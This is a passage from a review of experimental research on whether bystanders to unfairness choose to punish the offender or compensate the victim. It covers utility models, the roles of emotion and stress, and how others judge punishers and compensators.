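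In these studies, the government would normally carry out the sentence, so participants do not risk retaliation for a harsh answer. Van Doorn and Brouwers point out that the purpose of a crime vignette is often easy to guess, so participants may give the answer they think the researcher wants. But a vignette is more like the cases courts face than a dispute over $10 is. The two methods may produce different results partly because they involve different offences. A review by Roberts and Stalans, which Van Doorn and Brouwers summarise, found public support for restorative procedures, including compensation, especially when the offender is young, has no earlier offences or has committed a less serious crime.

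People may also want less punishment if the victim is content with how the case was handled. *A Victim-Centered Approach to Justice?* (Gromet, Okimoto and colleagues, 2012) reports three studies that asked participants about offenders who had already taken part in a restorative justice meeting. Participants were less eager for further punishment if the victim was satisfied with the meeting than if the victim was dissatisfied, and in one study this held regardless of how serious the offence was. Adams and Mullen's observers still wanted punishment after compensation, so the victim's satisfaction may affect people's desire to punish in a way that payment alone does not.

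### Stress

The observer's state can also affect the choice between punishing and compensating. In *Acute stress during witnessing injustice shifts third-party interventions from punishing the perpetrator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 27 men held a hand in ice water for three minutes, while 25 others used warm water. The men then lay in a brain scanner and watched unfair divisions of money. They could pay to lower the allocator's payoff, pay to raise the victim's, or keep their money. Those who intervened could then pay to change the other player's payoff as well.

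The researchers used the amounts each man spent to estimate two numbers. The first, α, represents how much he dislikes seeing someone treat another person unfairly, and determines how severely he punishes. The second, β, represents how much he dislikes seeing someone suffer unfair treatment, and determines how much he helps. The index of punishment bias, α − β, ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when a man punishes more severely relative to how much he helps. The index was lower in the stressed group, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.07 to 0.50.

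The men's choices provide weaker evidence. Across all the splits, stress did not significantly change the balance between punishment and help (p = 0.108). The researchers then looked at each level of unfairness and found a shift only at 80/20 and 90/10. In those rounds, stressed men helped more often, by somewhere between 1 and 31 percentage points. They also seemed to punish less often, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.058). They spent less on punishment and about the same on help.

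The researchers chose to focus on the most unfair splits after seeing the results, so the finding needs a replication that specifies those splits in advance. All the participants were men and the stress was physical, so women, or people under social pressure, might respond differently. The lower index means only that stressed men leaned less towards punishment than the others did, and it doesn't show that most of them preferred to help.

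### Conditions that favour each response

The table covers conditions that make one response more common or more attractive, even if the other remains the more popular choice.

| Condition | Response it favours | Evidence | Rests on one study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot compensate | Punishment | van Doorn and colleagues; Chavez and Bicchieri | No |
| A free option punishes and fully compensates at once | Punishment combined with compensation | FeldmanHall and colleagues | Yes, and Heffner and FeldmanHall's observers behaved differently |
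| The offender takes the victim's money | Possibly punishment | Stallen and colleagues found higher spending on punishment; Civai and colleagues found no preference | No, but the two studies disagree |
| The players divide a gain they earned together | Punishment | Liu and colleagues | Yes |
| The allocator has high status | More punishment; no direct comparison with compensation | *Punishing the privileged* | Yes |
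| The offence is a serious crime | Punishment, in ratings that cost nothing | Heffner and FeldmanHall; van Prooijen | No |
| The players divide a loss they incurred together | Compensation | Liu and colleagues | Yes |
| The victim is satisfied with a restorative meeting | Less punishment; no direct comparison with compensation | Gromet and colleagues | One paper with three studies |
| The observer is under acute physical stress | Compensation, for very unfair splits | Wang and colleagues | Yes |

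## Why does an observer choose one response over the other?

People who pay to intervene may want to narrow the gap between the allocator and the victim, avoid destroying money, punish the allocator for being unfair, or help someone they feel sorry for. Economists write motives like these as terms in an equation to work out which response each one favours. Psychologists more often measure or induce emotions, especially anger and compassion.

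### The choice as a calculation

A utility function gives higher numbers to outcomes a person prefers more. For a purely selfish observer, the number is the observer's own payoff. In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people also dislike inequality between themselves and others. In their function, a person's utility falls by α for each unit they have less than another player, and by β for each unit they have more.

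This leaves out the gap between the other two players, which is the unfairness the observer has just seen. A third weight, γ, applies to each unit by which the allocator has more than the victim. A fourth, ω, represents efficiency concern and adds to utility for each unit that the allocator and the victim hold between them. If the allocator ends up with x₁, the victim with x₂ and the observer with x₃, the observer's utility is:

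U = x₃ − α[max(x₁ − x₃, 0) + max(x₂ − x₃, 0)] − β[max(x₃ − x₁, 0) + max(x₃ − x₂, 0)] − γ max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + ω(x₁ + x₂)

The observer's own money has a weight of 1, so the other weights are measured in that money. An observer with a γ of 0.4 would pay up to 0.4 units to narrow the gap by one unit, if nothing else changed. The function adds up the differences between the observer and each of the two other players, as Wu and colleagues do. Fehr and Schmidt divide each sum by the number of other players, so an α of 0.3 here would be 0.6 in their version.

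In the 80/20 example, the observer has 50 units and may spend 10 at an impact ratio of 3. The table shows what each weight multiplies.

| Quantity | Weight | Keep | Punish | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer's own payoff | 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Units by which others are ahead of the observer | −α | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Units by which the observer is ahead of others | −β | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Gap between allocator and victim | −γ | 60 | 30 | 30 |
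| Allocator's and victim's total | ω | 100 | 70 | 130 |

Subtracting the punishment column from the compensation column, one row at a time, gives:

U(compensate) − U(punish) = (40 − 40) − α(50 − 10) − β(0 − 20) − γ(30 − 30) + ω(130 − 70) = −40α + 20β + 60ω

Both responses cost the observer 10, so the observer's own payoff cancels when the two are compared. Both also leave a gap of 30, so the γ term cancels too, and γ affects only whether the observer intervenes.

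If an observer has no concern for efficiency (ω = 0), they prefer compensation only if 20β exceeds 40α, or β is more than twice α. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is never larger than α, because people mind having less than others at least as much as they mind having more. Under that assumption, this observer will prefer punishment if they mind having less at all. An observer who does care about efficiency prefers compensation if ω is greater than (2α − β)/3.

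The exact threshold depends on how much the observer spends. If the observer spends less than 7.5 units, compensation doesn't lift the victim above the observer, and an observer with no concern for efficiency prefers compensation whenever β exceeds α, which Fehr and Schmidt's assumption also rules out. But the result depends on the observer starting with less than the allocator. An observer with 100 units would stay ahead of both players, by a total of 110 units after punishing and only 50 after compensating, so inequality aversion would favour compensation. Ohtsubo and colleagues gave their observers as much as the allocator had to divide, so inequality aversion could explain a preference for compensation in their game without any concern for efficiency.

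An observer with α = 0.3, β = 0.1, γ = 0.4 and ω = 0.2 gets a utility of 34 from keeping the money, 37 from punishing and 39 from compensating. This observer compensates, but would rather punish than do nothing. If ω falls to zero and the other weights stay the same, the utilities become 14, 23 and 13, so the observer punishes and would rather keep the money than compensate.

### A model with seven motives

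In a single game, different motives often lead to the same choice. Wu and colleagues designed the intervene-or-watch task to separate them. They combined five splits (50/50 to 90/10), five prices (10 to 50 tokens), two impact ratios (1.5 and 3) and the two responses, for a total of 100 conditions. Each participant in the Beijing sample and the later online sample saw every condition three times.

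Their full model contains the four weights above and three more. The first, κ, applies when an intervention leaves the victim with more than the allocator. A positive κ means that the observer likes this reversal, and a negative κ means that the observer dislikes it. The other two describe what the researchers call inequality discounting, which means acting as if the gap between the other players mattered less when intervening is expensive. The model multiplies the gap by:

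δ = 2 / (1 + e^(η × price/50))

If η is zero, δ is 1 and the observer counts the whole gap. If η is 5 and the price is 10 tokens, δ is about 0.54, so the observer treats a gap of 60 as if it were about 32. One version of η applies to the gap that remains if the observer does nothing, and makes an expensive offer easier to refuse. The other applies to the gap that remains after the observer intervenes. An observer with a high value of this second η gives little weight to the gap left after a costly intervention, even if the intervention barely narrowed it.

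| Parameter | Motive | Response it favours at equal price and impact |
|---|---|---|
| α | Dislike of having less than another player | Punishment, if the observer starts behind the allocator |
| β | Dislike of having more than another player | Compensation, in the 80/20 example |
| γ | Dislike of the gap between allocator and victim | Neither |
| ω | Efficiency concern | Compensation |
| κ | Liking or dislike for putting the victim ahead | Neither |
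| η for inaction | Discounting the gap left by doing nothing | Neither |
| η for action | Discounting the gap left after intervening | Neither |

The last column follows from the equations. Punishment and compensation change the gap by the same amount, so an observer who cares only about the gap has no reason to prefer one over the other.

People don't always choose the option with the higher utility, so the model turns the difference in utility into a probability. An observer accepts an offer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λd)), where d is the utility of accepting minus the utility of refusing, and a larger λ makes choices less random. With a λ of 0.2, the observer in the numerical example would accept the offer to compensate 73% of the time and the offer to punish 65% of the time. Small differences in utility can therefore lead observers who consider one offer at a time to accept offers to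 compensate modestly more often than offers to punish.

Wu and colleagues compared seven models. The simplest assumed a fixed probability of intervening, and the next included only self-interest. The researchers then added, one at a time, inequality between the observer and the others, the allocator–victim gap, efficiency concern, reversal and inequality discounting. They fitted each model to each person's decisions and scored it with a measure that rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. Every addition improved the score, and the full model scored best in both samples. When the researchers simulated data from the simpler models, the full model never fit best, so its better score on the real data doesn't seem to come from extra parameters fitting noise.

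As the price of intervening rose, students intervened less and also responded less to how unfair the split was. The model includes inequality discounting because simply adding up separate motives cannot easily reproduce this interaction. Students also tended to favour putting the victim ahead of the allocator, although earlier studies had found that people dislike reversing other people's ranks. Wu and colleagues suggest that this dislike may apply only when luck caused the original inequality.

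### Three types of observer

People differ widely in ways that averages hide. Wu and colleagues grouped the Beijing students by their pattern of choices and found that three groups described the data best. The same three groups appeared among the online participants, along with others.

| Type | Beijing | Online | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice warriors | 35% | 17% | Intervene often, especially when the split is very unfair and the price is low |
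| Pragmatic helpers | 18% | 17% | Intervene often whatever the split or price, and prefer helping |
| Rational moralists | 47% | 27% | Rarely intervene unless it costs very little |
| Other patterns | – | 39% | Respond to one feature of the offer, or choose apparently at random |

The rational moralists gave the least in a dictator game they played before the main task, and they scored as the most selfish on a questionnaire. Justice warriors had the highest average empathy score, though the difference in empathy between the types was statistically clear only online.

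Three parameters differed significantly between the types. Justice warriors had the highest discounting after action, pragmatic helpers had the highest κ, and rational moralists had the highest discounting after inaction. None of these parameters makes an observer prefer one response over the other when both have the same price and impact. The differences between the types therefore explain more about how readily people intervene than about why they help rather than punish. Even the pragmatic helpers' preference for helping must depend partly on α, β and ω, which did not differ significantly between the types.

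Wu and colleagues attribute the other online patterns to low effort, because the participants who showed them did worse on attention checks. A simpler model, which only weighs the features of the offer, fitted these participants better. They include 72 people who consistently accepted offers to help and refused offers to punish. Some of the 72 may have been following a rule against harming anyone, but the group also ignored the split and the price, so carelessness is at least as plausible.

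### Efficiency concern and theft

The model may also explain why observers in an experiment by Stallen and colleagues spent more on punishing a player who took another's chips than on compensating the victim. Wu and colleagues assumed that people stop caring about the total when the offence is theft, so they set ω to zero. They otherwise kept the weights they had estimated from the Beijing students and simulated the taking game. The simulation reproduced the higher spending on punishment, most closely with the justice warriors' weights. Setting ω to zero for victims who can punish their own allocator also reproduced the finding that victims punish more than observers do.

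This works because removing 60ω from the formula for the 80/20 example leaves only −40α + 20β, which is negative for anyone who dislikes being behind at least as much as being ahead. The simulation shows that losing concern for efficiency could explain the result, but it doesn't show that theft causes that loss. The researchers already knew which way the preference had gone when they set ω to zero. Adding a motive to punish thieves would have shifted the simulation in the same direction.

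Two more experiments with taking also suggest that theft doesn't reliably remove people's concern for efficiency. In the last of three studies on anger, van Doorn and colleagues told 88 German students that one player had taken all €10 belonging to another. Each student had €5 in cash and could divide it freely, with an impact ratio of 2. On average they spent €1.14 on compensation and €0.75 on punishment. Twenty-eight only compensated, 4 only punished, 34 did both and 22 did neither. Civai and colleagues, who used the same kind of taking game as Stallen and colleagues, found no clear preference for compensation or punishment.

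### What a good fit says about motives

The full model predicts choices well across 100 conditions, and the result held in a much larger sample with the analysis planned in advance. This is good evidence that one or two motives are not enough to explain the choices, but weaker evidence that people have the particular motives in the model. Wu and colleagues write that people behave "as if" they underestimate inequality, since refusing an expensive offer doesn't show what the person was thinking. They compared the full model only with others built from similar parts, and the main comparison included no term for anger or for what the allocator deserved. They also left out reputation, which anonymous one-off choices are meant to exclude.

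Efficiency concern explains the preference for compensation, but it is the hardest motive to interpret. Suppose the observer gives separate weights to the allocator's payoff, ω₁, and the victim's payoff, ω₂. Punishment takes 30 units from the allocator and lowers the observer's utility by 30ω₁, while compensation gives 30 units to the victim and raises it by 30ω₂. The utility of compensating minus that of punishing is then −40α + 20β + 30ω₁ + 30ω₂. A high ω₂ could reflect sympathy for the victim, and a high ω₁ could reflect reluctance to hurt the allocator. Either motive could lead to the same choice as a dislike of waste. Because the model uses a single weight for both players, we can't tell from a positive ω which of these motives the observer has.

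A payoff model also treats situations with the same payoffs as identical, even if those payoffs came about for different reasons. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intentions versus outcomes*, varied the allocator's intentions and the fairness of the outcome separately in four experiments. Observers compensated victims of unfair outcomes even when allocators had no control over the outcome, and in that case intentions did not affect compensation. When allocators had partial control, unfair intentions also mattered. In both cases, punishment depended on intentions and outcomes together, and people responded more strongly to a bad intention when the outcome was also unfair.

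### Does anger lead to punishment?

A simple psychological account is that anger at the allocator leads observers to punish, while compassion for the victim leads them to compensate. In the equation, anger would make ω₁ negative and compassion would make ω₂ larger. The evidence fits the link between compassion and compensation better than the link between anger and punishment.

Lotz had students rate their emotions as soon as they learned that the allocator had kept everything. The negative emotions fell into two groups. Outrage included feeling angry, hostile and shocked, while inward emotions included feeling fearful, nervous, confused and guilty. Outrage correlated almost as strongly with compensation (0.38) as with punishment (0.41), although Lotz had expected it to go with punishment. Inward emotions correlated more strongly with compensation (0.36) than with punishment (0.13), as Lotz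 had predicted.

Inward emotions predicted compensation only when the victim knew about the allocator's choice. When the victim thought a lottery had decided the outcome, the link disappeared, even though the victim had the same amount of money. Lotz suggests that observers may compensate more in response to the victim's suffering than to the unfair division, or partly to gain gratitude. The published version, *Punitive versus compensatory reactions to injustice*, interprets the inward emotions as feelings of threat. These emotions are a poor measure of compassion, because someone can be nervous or guilty without feeling sorry for the victim.

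These are correlations, and people who are upset by injustice may spend more on everything. Van Doorn and colleagues therefore induced anger in their experiment with the 60/40 split. Students who had recalled being angry spent €4.49 on compensation, compared with €2.51 among those who had recalled an ordinary day. They also spent more on punishment, €2.46 compared with €1.80, but that difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that anger can cause people to help.

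The case is weaker than these averages suggest. Without three people who spent unusually large amounts, the effect on compensation was no longer significant (p = 0.079). The share of people who punished rose about as much as the share who compensated. In the anger group, 65% compensated and 44% punished, compared with 54% and 32% in the other group. The clearest change was in the share who did both, which rose from 25% to 43%. The task also made people sadder and guiltier, and either feeling could have made them more generous. The study provides stronger support for the idea that angry people intervene more than for the idea that they punish less.

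Other experiments support the link between anger and compensation. Van Doorn and Brouwers report that in *Testing the Prosocial Effectiveness of the Prototypical Moral Emotions* (Van de Vyver and Abrams, 2015), outraged observers compensated the victim more than other observers did but did not punish more. The focus of the anger seems to matter too. Gummerum, Van Dillen and colleagues (2016) induced anger on the victim's behalf in some observers and self-focused anger in others, and the first group spent more on compensation.

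Anger may even be the main reason people compensate someone who has been wronged. In *Why We Help The Wronged*, Thulin (2017) let participants pay to restore money an investor had lost, either because someone broke a social norm or for another reason, such as bad luck. Moral outrage motivated compensation for losses caused by norm violations, while empathic concern motivated it for other losses. This held both for people's general tendencies to feel each emotion and when Thulin manipulated the emotions. So compassion may explain less about why people help the victims of unfair allocators than about why they help the unlucky.

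van Doorn and colleagues argue that anger makes people want to restore fairness, and that the available options determine how they do it. A victim can often only strike back, whereas an observer can also help. On this view, anger works less like a negative ω₁ than like a larger γ, which gives the observer a stronger reason to intervene without favouring either response. The observer's other motives then decide between the two. This fits the results for people who are angry at the time, but a hot temper seems to work differently. In the same study, students who described themselves as easily angered spent more on punishment and no more on compensation.

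### Compassion and the choice between responses

The evidence that compassion leads people to compensate victims is more consistent. Among the 53 students who intervened in Leliveld's forced-choice experiment, each extra point on the empathic concern scale multiplied the odds of choosing compensation over punishment by 2.75. Empathic concern predicted which response they chose but not how many chips they spent on it.

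Leliveld had reasoned that empathic people should be reluctant to punish because they care about everyone, including the person who caused the harm. A forced choice cannot show this reluctance, because an empathic student who compensated could not also punish, even if they wanted to.

In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017) avoided the problem by giving 170 people only the option to punish and another 170 only the option to compensate. More compassionate people spent more on compensation (a correlation of 0.27). They also spent slightly more on punishment, though this correlation was not quite significant (0.14, p = 0.07). Chance could explain the difference between the two correlations. But if compassion made people unwilling to punish, the second correlation should have been negative.

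Zhao and colleagues' participants also played the dictator game as allocators, so the researchers could check whether compassionate people are simply more generous. The amount people gave as allocators predicted how much they spent on both compensation and punishment. When the researchers controlled for this amount, compassion still predicted compensation, but its weak link with punishment disappeared. Generosity explains some of what looks like compensation, since 29% of those who could compensate gave the recipient money even after an equal split.

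People who scored high on politeness, meaning respect for others and restraint from aggression, gave more as allocators, but politeness did not independently predict either response to someone else's unfairness. Treating others fairly and intervening when someone else is unfair therefore seem to draw partly on different traits. Most punishers were still fair themselves, as Zhao and colleagues classed 75 of the 88 as having given at least 40% when they were allocators.

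Some evidence links compassion directly to punishment. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, anger at the allocator and compassion for the recipient both helped to explain why intentions and outcomes affected compensation. For punishment, it was compassion that explained why an allocator's bad intentions mattered more when the outcome was unfair. This is almost the reverse of the simple account, although such analyses usually rely on self-reported emotions and cannot rule out other causes. Helen Weng, a researcher quoted by UW–Madison, says compassion includes a wish to relieve suffering as well as a feeling of concern, so someone who wants to prevent further suffering may decide to punish.

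Compassion can also restrain punishment. In their review, Van Doorn and Brouwers describe a 2011 study by Condon and DeSteno in which compassion reduced people's desire to punish an offender, even when they felt it for someone other than the offender or the victim. They also describe a study of adolescents who saw a peer being left out. Those who were better at working out how the peer felt compensated the peer more and punished the excluders more. Understanding a victim's feelings may therefore strengthen both responses, while a general feeling of compassion makes people less inclined to punish the offender.

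### Wanting the allocator to pay

Some people punish because they think an offender deserves it. People often say they favour punishing crime to deter it, but their decisions suggest otherwise. Van Doorn and Brouwers report that in a 2006 study by Carlsmith, participants deciding on a prison sentence asked more often about the harm done and any extenuating circumstances than about the risk of further violence. In a 2012 study by Aharoni and Fridlund, participants recommended punishment even when it could not deter anyone. The Mark and Rick experiments suggest the same about money games, since the prospect of further rounds did not clearly increase punishment.

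Adams and Mullen found that people were less willing to compensate the victim of a crime after hearing that the offender had been punished, but just as willing to punish the offender after hearing that the victim had been compensated. If observers wanted only to close the gap, each response should reduce the desire for the other equally. Punishment therefore seems to serve a purpose that compensation does not, at least for crimes.

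Van Doorn and Brouwers suggest that punishment is the more intuitive response, and that people think harder about the victim when they have to spend their own money. This could explain why people seem so punitive when they rate crimes without spending anything. The explanation fits less well with Heffner and FeldmanHall's experiment, in which people could take money from the allocator at no cost once the victim had been fully compensated, and most chose not to.

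### Reluctance to do harm

An observer may also avoid punishing the allocator because punishment hurts someone. Van Doorn and colleagues connect the preference for compensation with the do-no-harm principle, which holds that people are reluctant to harm one person even when doing so would bring some benefit. Leliveld adds that compensation is safer, because a punished person may retaliate. Retaliation is hardly possible in an anonymous game played once, but observers may bring this caution from everyday life.

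The Mark and Rick experiments give this idea some support. When the researchers removed the option to compensate, most of those who would have used it seem to have kept their money instead of punishing. But if people only dislike inflicting the harm personally, they should be more willing to punish when somebody else carries out the decision, and they were not. A reluctance to see the allocator harmed at all would explain both results, as would a concern for efficiency, because punishment in these games always destroys money.

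Separating the two explanations requires a way to take money from the allocator without reducing the total. The closest existing case is the option to reverse the split in FeldmanHall and colleagues' 2014 experiment. Observers often chose this option, which suggests that many are willing to harm an unfair allocator, at least when intervening costs them nothing.

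## How do other people judge compensators and punishers?

People usually think well of an observer who steps in, and they think better of one who compensates the victim than of one who punishes the allocator. A good reputation is useful if it leads others to trust the observer or choose them as a partner. Observers may therefore favour the response that earns them the better reputation, even if they don't do so consciously.

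### Why paying to intervene can show good character

In an example from Live Science's *The Evolution of Moral Outrage*, Dan criticises a colleague, Ted, for going on Facebook at work. Another colleague, Charlotte, may conclude that Dan wouldn't slack off himself if he had an important project. For her to be right, criticising Ted has to be more worthwhile for reliable people than for unreliable ones.

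The example illustrates a model from *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016). In the model, each observer is either trustworthy or exploitative. An onlooker sees how the observer responds, but not which type they are, and decides whether to accept them as a partner. Jordan and colleagues argue that trustworthy people usually lose less on balance by punishing, because they gain more from protecting others (the victim may return the favour, for example) and tend to have more partners who can shield them from retaliation.

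Suppose there are 100 trustworthy and 100 exploitative observers, and an onlooker gains 1 unit from each trustworthy partner and loses 2 from each exploitative one. For 40 of the trustworthy observers and 10 of the exploitative ones, a good reputation is worth more than what they give up to punish. If these 50 punish, the onlooker gains 40 − 20 = 20 units by accepting them as partners, but would lose 180 − 60 = 120 by accepting everyone else. The onlooker should therefore accept only punishers, which gives observers a reason to punish.

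Suppose observers can also share money with a stranger, and sharing is cheap for 80 of the trustworthy observers and 10 of the exploitative ones. If the two costs are independent, the onlooker sees four groups of observers.

| What is cheap for the observer | Trustworthy | Exploitative | Onlooker's total from accepting the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing and punishing | 32 | 1 | +30 |
| Sharing only | 48 | 9 | +30 |
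| Punishing only | 8 | 9 | −10 |
| Neither | 12 | 81 | −150 |

The onlooker should now accept everyone who shares and ignore punishment. An observer who punishes but doesn't share has passed up the better signal, which counts against them more than the punishment helps. The model therefore predicts that people will punish less, and gain less from it, when they could also help someone directly.

Jordan and colleagues tested this with about 1,200 pairs of online participants. One member of each pair had the chance to punish a selfish person, to share money with a stranger, or to do both in separate games. The pair then played a trust game. The other member, the onlooker, sent some money, the researchers tripled it, and the first member decided how much to return. The lower two rows of the table compare people who punished or shared with people who had the same chance but did not.

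| Outcome | Punishing, with no chance to share | Punishing, with a chance to share | Sharing, with no chance to punish | Sharing, with a chance to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who did it | 41% | 30% | 81% | 82% |
| Extra money onlookers sent them (percentage points) | 16 | 4 | 39 | 37 |
| Extra money they returned (percentage points) | 8 | −0.3 | 25 | 22 |

Punishment lost most of its value as a signal when people could also share money, but the chance to punish hardly affected the signal value of sharing. These results support the model, but they aren't a direct comparison of punishment and compensation, because the shared money went to a stranger rather than to the victim of an unfair division.

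### Rewards and partners when money is at stake

*Third-party punishers are rewarded, but third-party helpers even more so* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) compared how people reward punishers and helpers. Depending on their group, observers of a dictator game could punish the allocator, help the recipient, or choose between the two. A fourth player saw what the observer did and could reward them. Observers who punished a selfish allocator were more likely to be rewarded than those who did nothing, and those who helped the victim did better still.

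Whether onlookers admire punishers depends on the setting. In *The Evaluation of Second- and Third-Party Punishers*, undergraduates rated punishers favourably in a third-party punishment game but not in a public goods game, where members of a group decide how much to contribute to a common fund.

In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani, 2022), some observers could only punish an unfair allocator and others could only compensate the victim, at an impact ratio of 1 (each unit spent changed the target's payoff by one unit). Some onlookers then chose a partner for a trust game with real money, either from two punishers or from two compensators. When the two had spent different amounts, onlookers chose the bigger spender in 63 of 65 cases for compensators, but in only 36 of 56 for punishers.

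In the trust game, onlookers sent more money to partners who had spent more on compensation or punishment, with no clear difference between the two. About half of the onlookers failed at least one comprehension question, so some may not have understood what they were choosing. But when the researchers excluded everyone who had failed a question, the link between a partner's spending and the onlooker's trust became stronger.

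### How much better compensators look

The largest body of evidence is *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* (Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman, 2021), which reports 24 studies with 21,296 participants. In most of them, participants read about a game in which one player takes 50 of another's 100 cents. An observer with 10 cents then spends them all, either to remove 50 cents from the taker or to give 50 cents to the victim. Participants rated the observer and usually said which response they would have chosen themselves.

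The table gives effect sizes as partial omega-squared, which estimates the share of the variation in ratings that depends on whether the observer compensated or punished, after setting aside the variation due to participants' own preferences.

| Rating of the observer or the response | Participants | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy and moral | 1,002 | 12% |
| Trustworthy and moral, repeat study | 981 | 13% |
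| Trustworthy, moral and warm | 806 | 22% |
| Generous | 989 | 25% |
| Praiseworthy | 819 | 8% |
| Blameworthy | 814 | 2% |
| Competent | 806 | Less than 1% |

Participants rated compensators higher than punishers on every measure except competence. They saw compensators as more generous even though both observers gave up the same 10 cents. Punishers still scored above the midpoint for trustworthiness and morality, so people didn't dislike them. Participants who would have punished also rated compensators as more moral, though by a smaller margin, and rated punishers as more competent.

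Once observers had compensated the victim in full, doing more did not improve their reputation. Those who returned the 50 cents and also took 50 from the taker looked no more moral than those who only returned the money. Giving the victim 100 cents didn't improve an observer's reputation either. Observers who split their 10 cents between the two responses, repaying only half the loss, were rated lower than those who repaid all of it. Compensators were still rated higher than punishers when the sums were multiplied by 10,000, so that the taker stole $5,000.

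The preference also appeared outside games. In a workplace story, a manager had wrongly denied an employee a promotion. Participants rated a leader's trustworthiness at 7.50 out of 9 when the leader promoted and compensated the employee, 5.80 when the leader fired the manager, and 7.65 when the leader did both. The gap was smaller when people described events from their own lives, at 7.91 for someone who supported a victim and 7.38 for someone who stood up to a wrongdoer. A pilot study about a violent attack in a park found no clear preference, so compensators may not have the same advantage when someone has to stop the harm.

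### Choosing a partner and trusting one

Dhaliwal and colleagues asked 405 people whether they would rather have a compensator or a punisher as their partner in a trust game, and asked another 405 the same question about a dictator game in which the partner would divide the money. Both groups chose the compensator more often. Even people who would have punished preferred compensators, though less strongly, which is evidence against the idea that people simply like those who act as they would. Participants also judged observers by their intentions, choosing those who had meant to compensate even if the attempt went wrong.

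The amounts that participants said they would send did not always match their choice of partner. When the researchers assigned the partner, participants trusted a partner with more money if that partner had responded as they would have, whether by compensating or by punishing. Averaged over both groups, the amounts sent to compensators and punishers did not differ significantly. In a later study that also included observers who did nothing or mixed the two responses, compensators received more than punishers. Dhaliwal and colleagues had not expected people to prefer one partner and trust another with more money, and they offer no explanation. Both the choices and the transfers were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by choosing the partner who sounded nicer.

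Dhaliwal and colleagues suggest that compensation gives a clearer signal because it resembles ordinary cooperation, in which one person gives something up to benefit another. People can have other reasons to punish, such as deterring attacks on themselves or hurting a rival, so an onlooker must guess at the motive.

### Whether compensators deserve their reputation

Reputation can sustain costly intervention only if onlookers who judge people by how they intervene are right often enough to keep doing so. Dhaliwal and colleagues therefore asked participants how much they would return in a trust game. Those who had chosen to compensate returned about 5% more than those who had chosen to punish (p = 0.042). In a repeat with 950 people, the difference was about 2% and not significant. So if compensators are more trustworthy than punishers, the difference on this measure is small.

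Batistoni and colleagues found a clearer difference when real money was at stake. Observers who had spent more on either response returned more, but spending nothing on compensation was a stronger sign of an untrustworthy partner than spending nothing on punishment. Ohtsubo and colleagues found that observers who helped victims also tended to reward generous allocators, while punishers did not. Helping may therefore reflect a broader willingness to benefit others.

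Scores on personality questionnaires differed much more in the workplace study. Its 644 participants said whether, as the leader, they would compensate or punish, and filled in questionnaires on Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism and psychopathy.

| Trait | Average among those who would compensate | Average among those who would punish |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 3.44 | 3.78 |
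| Narcissism | 3.63 | 4.31 |
| Psychopathy | 3.08 | 4.40 |

The difference in psychopathy is about one standard deviation, which is large for a link between a questionnaire and a single choice. Dhaliwal and colleagues call this robust evidence that compensation is an honest signal, but it comes from one study with a forced choice about an imaginary case. Careless answers could explain part of the difference. Someone who answers at random is as likely to punish as to compensate, and only 26% of participants chose punishment, so careless people would make up a larger share of punishers than of compensators. They would raise the punishers' average psychopathy score, because random answers average near the middle of the scale and most people score below it. The researchers excluded participants who failed comprehension questions, which should have reduced this problem but may not have removed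 it.

### Choosing the reputation one wants

People can predict how others will judge them. Dhaliwal and colleagues asked 204 participants to choose a response and predict how others would rate them. Those who compensated expected higher moral ratings than those who punished expected. Even so, 39% chose to punish. In another study, three quarters of participants thought the victim would rather receive compensation, and those who had chosen to punish were just as likely to think so.

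People's choices also depend on what they think others do. In a study with 605 participants, researchers told some people that most earlier participants had punished, told others that most had compensated, and gave the rest no information. Most people compensated if they were told that most others had, or if they were told nothing. Those told that most others had punished were about equally likely to choose either response. People seem to assume that compensation is the norm, so hearing this changes little, while hearing that most others punish makes punishment more acceptable.

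Which response improves an observer's reputation depends partly on the role they want to fill. In the workplace study, 74% of participants would have compensated the employee. This rose to 78% when they were asked what they would do to seem like a warm, caring leader, but fell to 39% when they were asked what they would do to seem tough and competent. Participants also thought the leader who fired the manager was better suited to being a tough leader than the one who only compensated the employee.

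### When the observer had no alternative

How people judge an observer who compensates or punishes may depend on whether the observer could have done the other instead. In *Third-Party Punishment or Compensation?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) asked students in Shanghai to rate observers of an 80/20 split for niceness, trustworthiness, concern for the group and respectability. One group of 103 students rated observers who could only compensate or could only punish, and another 107 rated observers who could choose between the two. Compensators received higher total scores than punishers only in the second group.

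The first result needs a qualification because the total scores in that group included observers who had kept their money. Students thought worse of someone who declined to compensate than of someone who declined to punish, which offset the higher scores of generous compensators. When observers spent half their money, the largest amount, compensators scored higher than punishers even though observers in that group could not choose between compensating and punishing.

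Niceness accounts for most of that difference. Students thought generous compensators were nicer than punishers, but not more trustworthy, more respectable or more concerned for the group. When observers could choose between compensating and punishing, compensators scored higher on all four traits. People therefore seem to see helping as nicer either way, but judge someone's character more broadly only if that person could have punished instead.

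Most of the evidence concerns adults, and children may judge differently. According to developmental research cited in *Signaling when no one is watching* (Jordan and Rand, 2019), third-party punishment has early roots in childhood. This finding concerns when children begin to punish and leaves open whether they think better of punishers or compensators.

### Reputation in anonymous games

Reputation is an awkward explanation for choices in anonymous games, because observers who cared only about their good name would keep their money.

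Secrecy changes what people do. Li and colleagues told some students that other participants would learn their choices, and told other students that their choices would stay secret. Students who could either compensate or punish intervened in 71% of unfair divisions when their choices were public and 54% when they were secret. They compensated more often than they punished in public, but punished more often in secret. The study shows that an audience can shift the balance towards compensation. But Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that punishment is people's real reaction and compensation a strategy for gaining a good name, since anonymous observers in several other experiments preferred to compensate.

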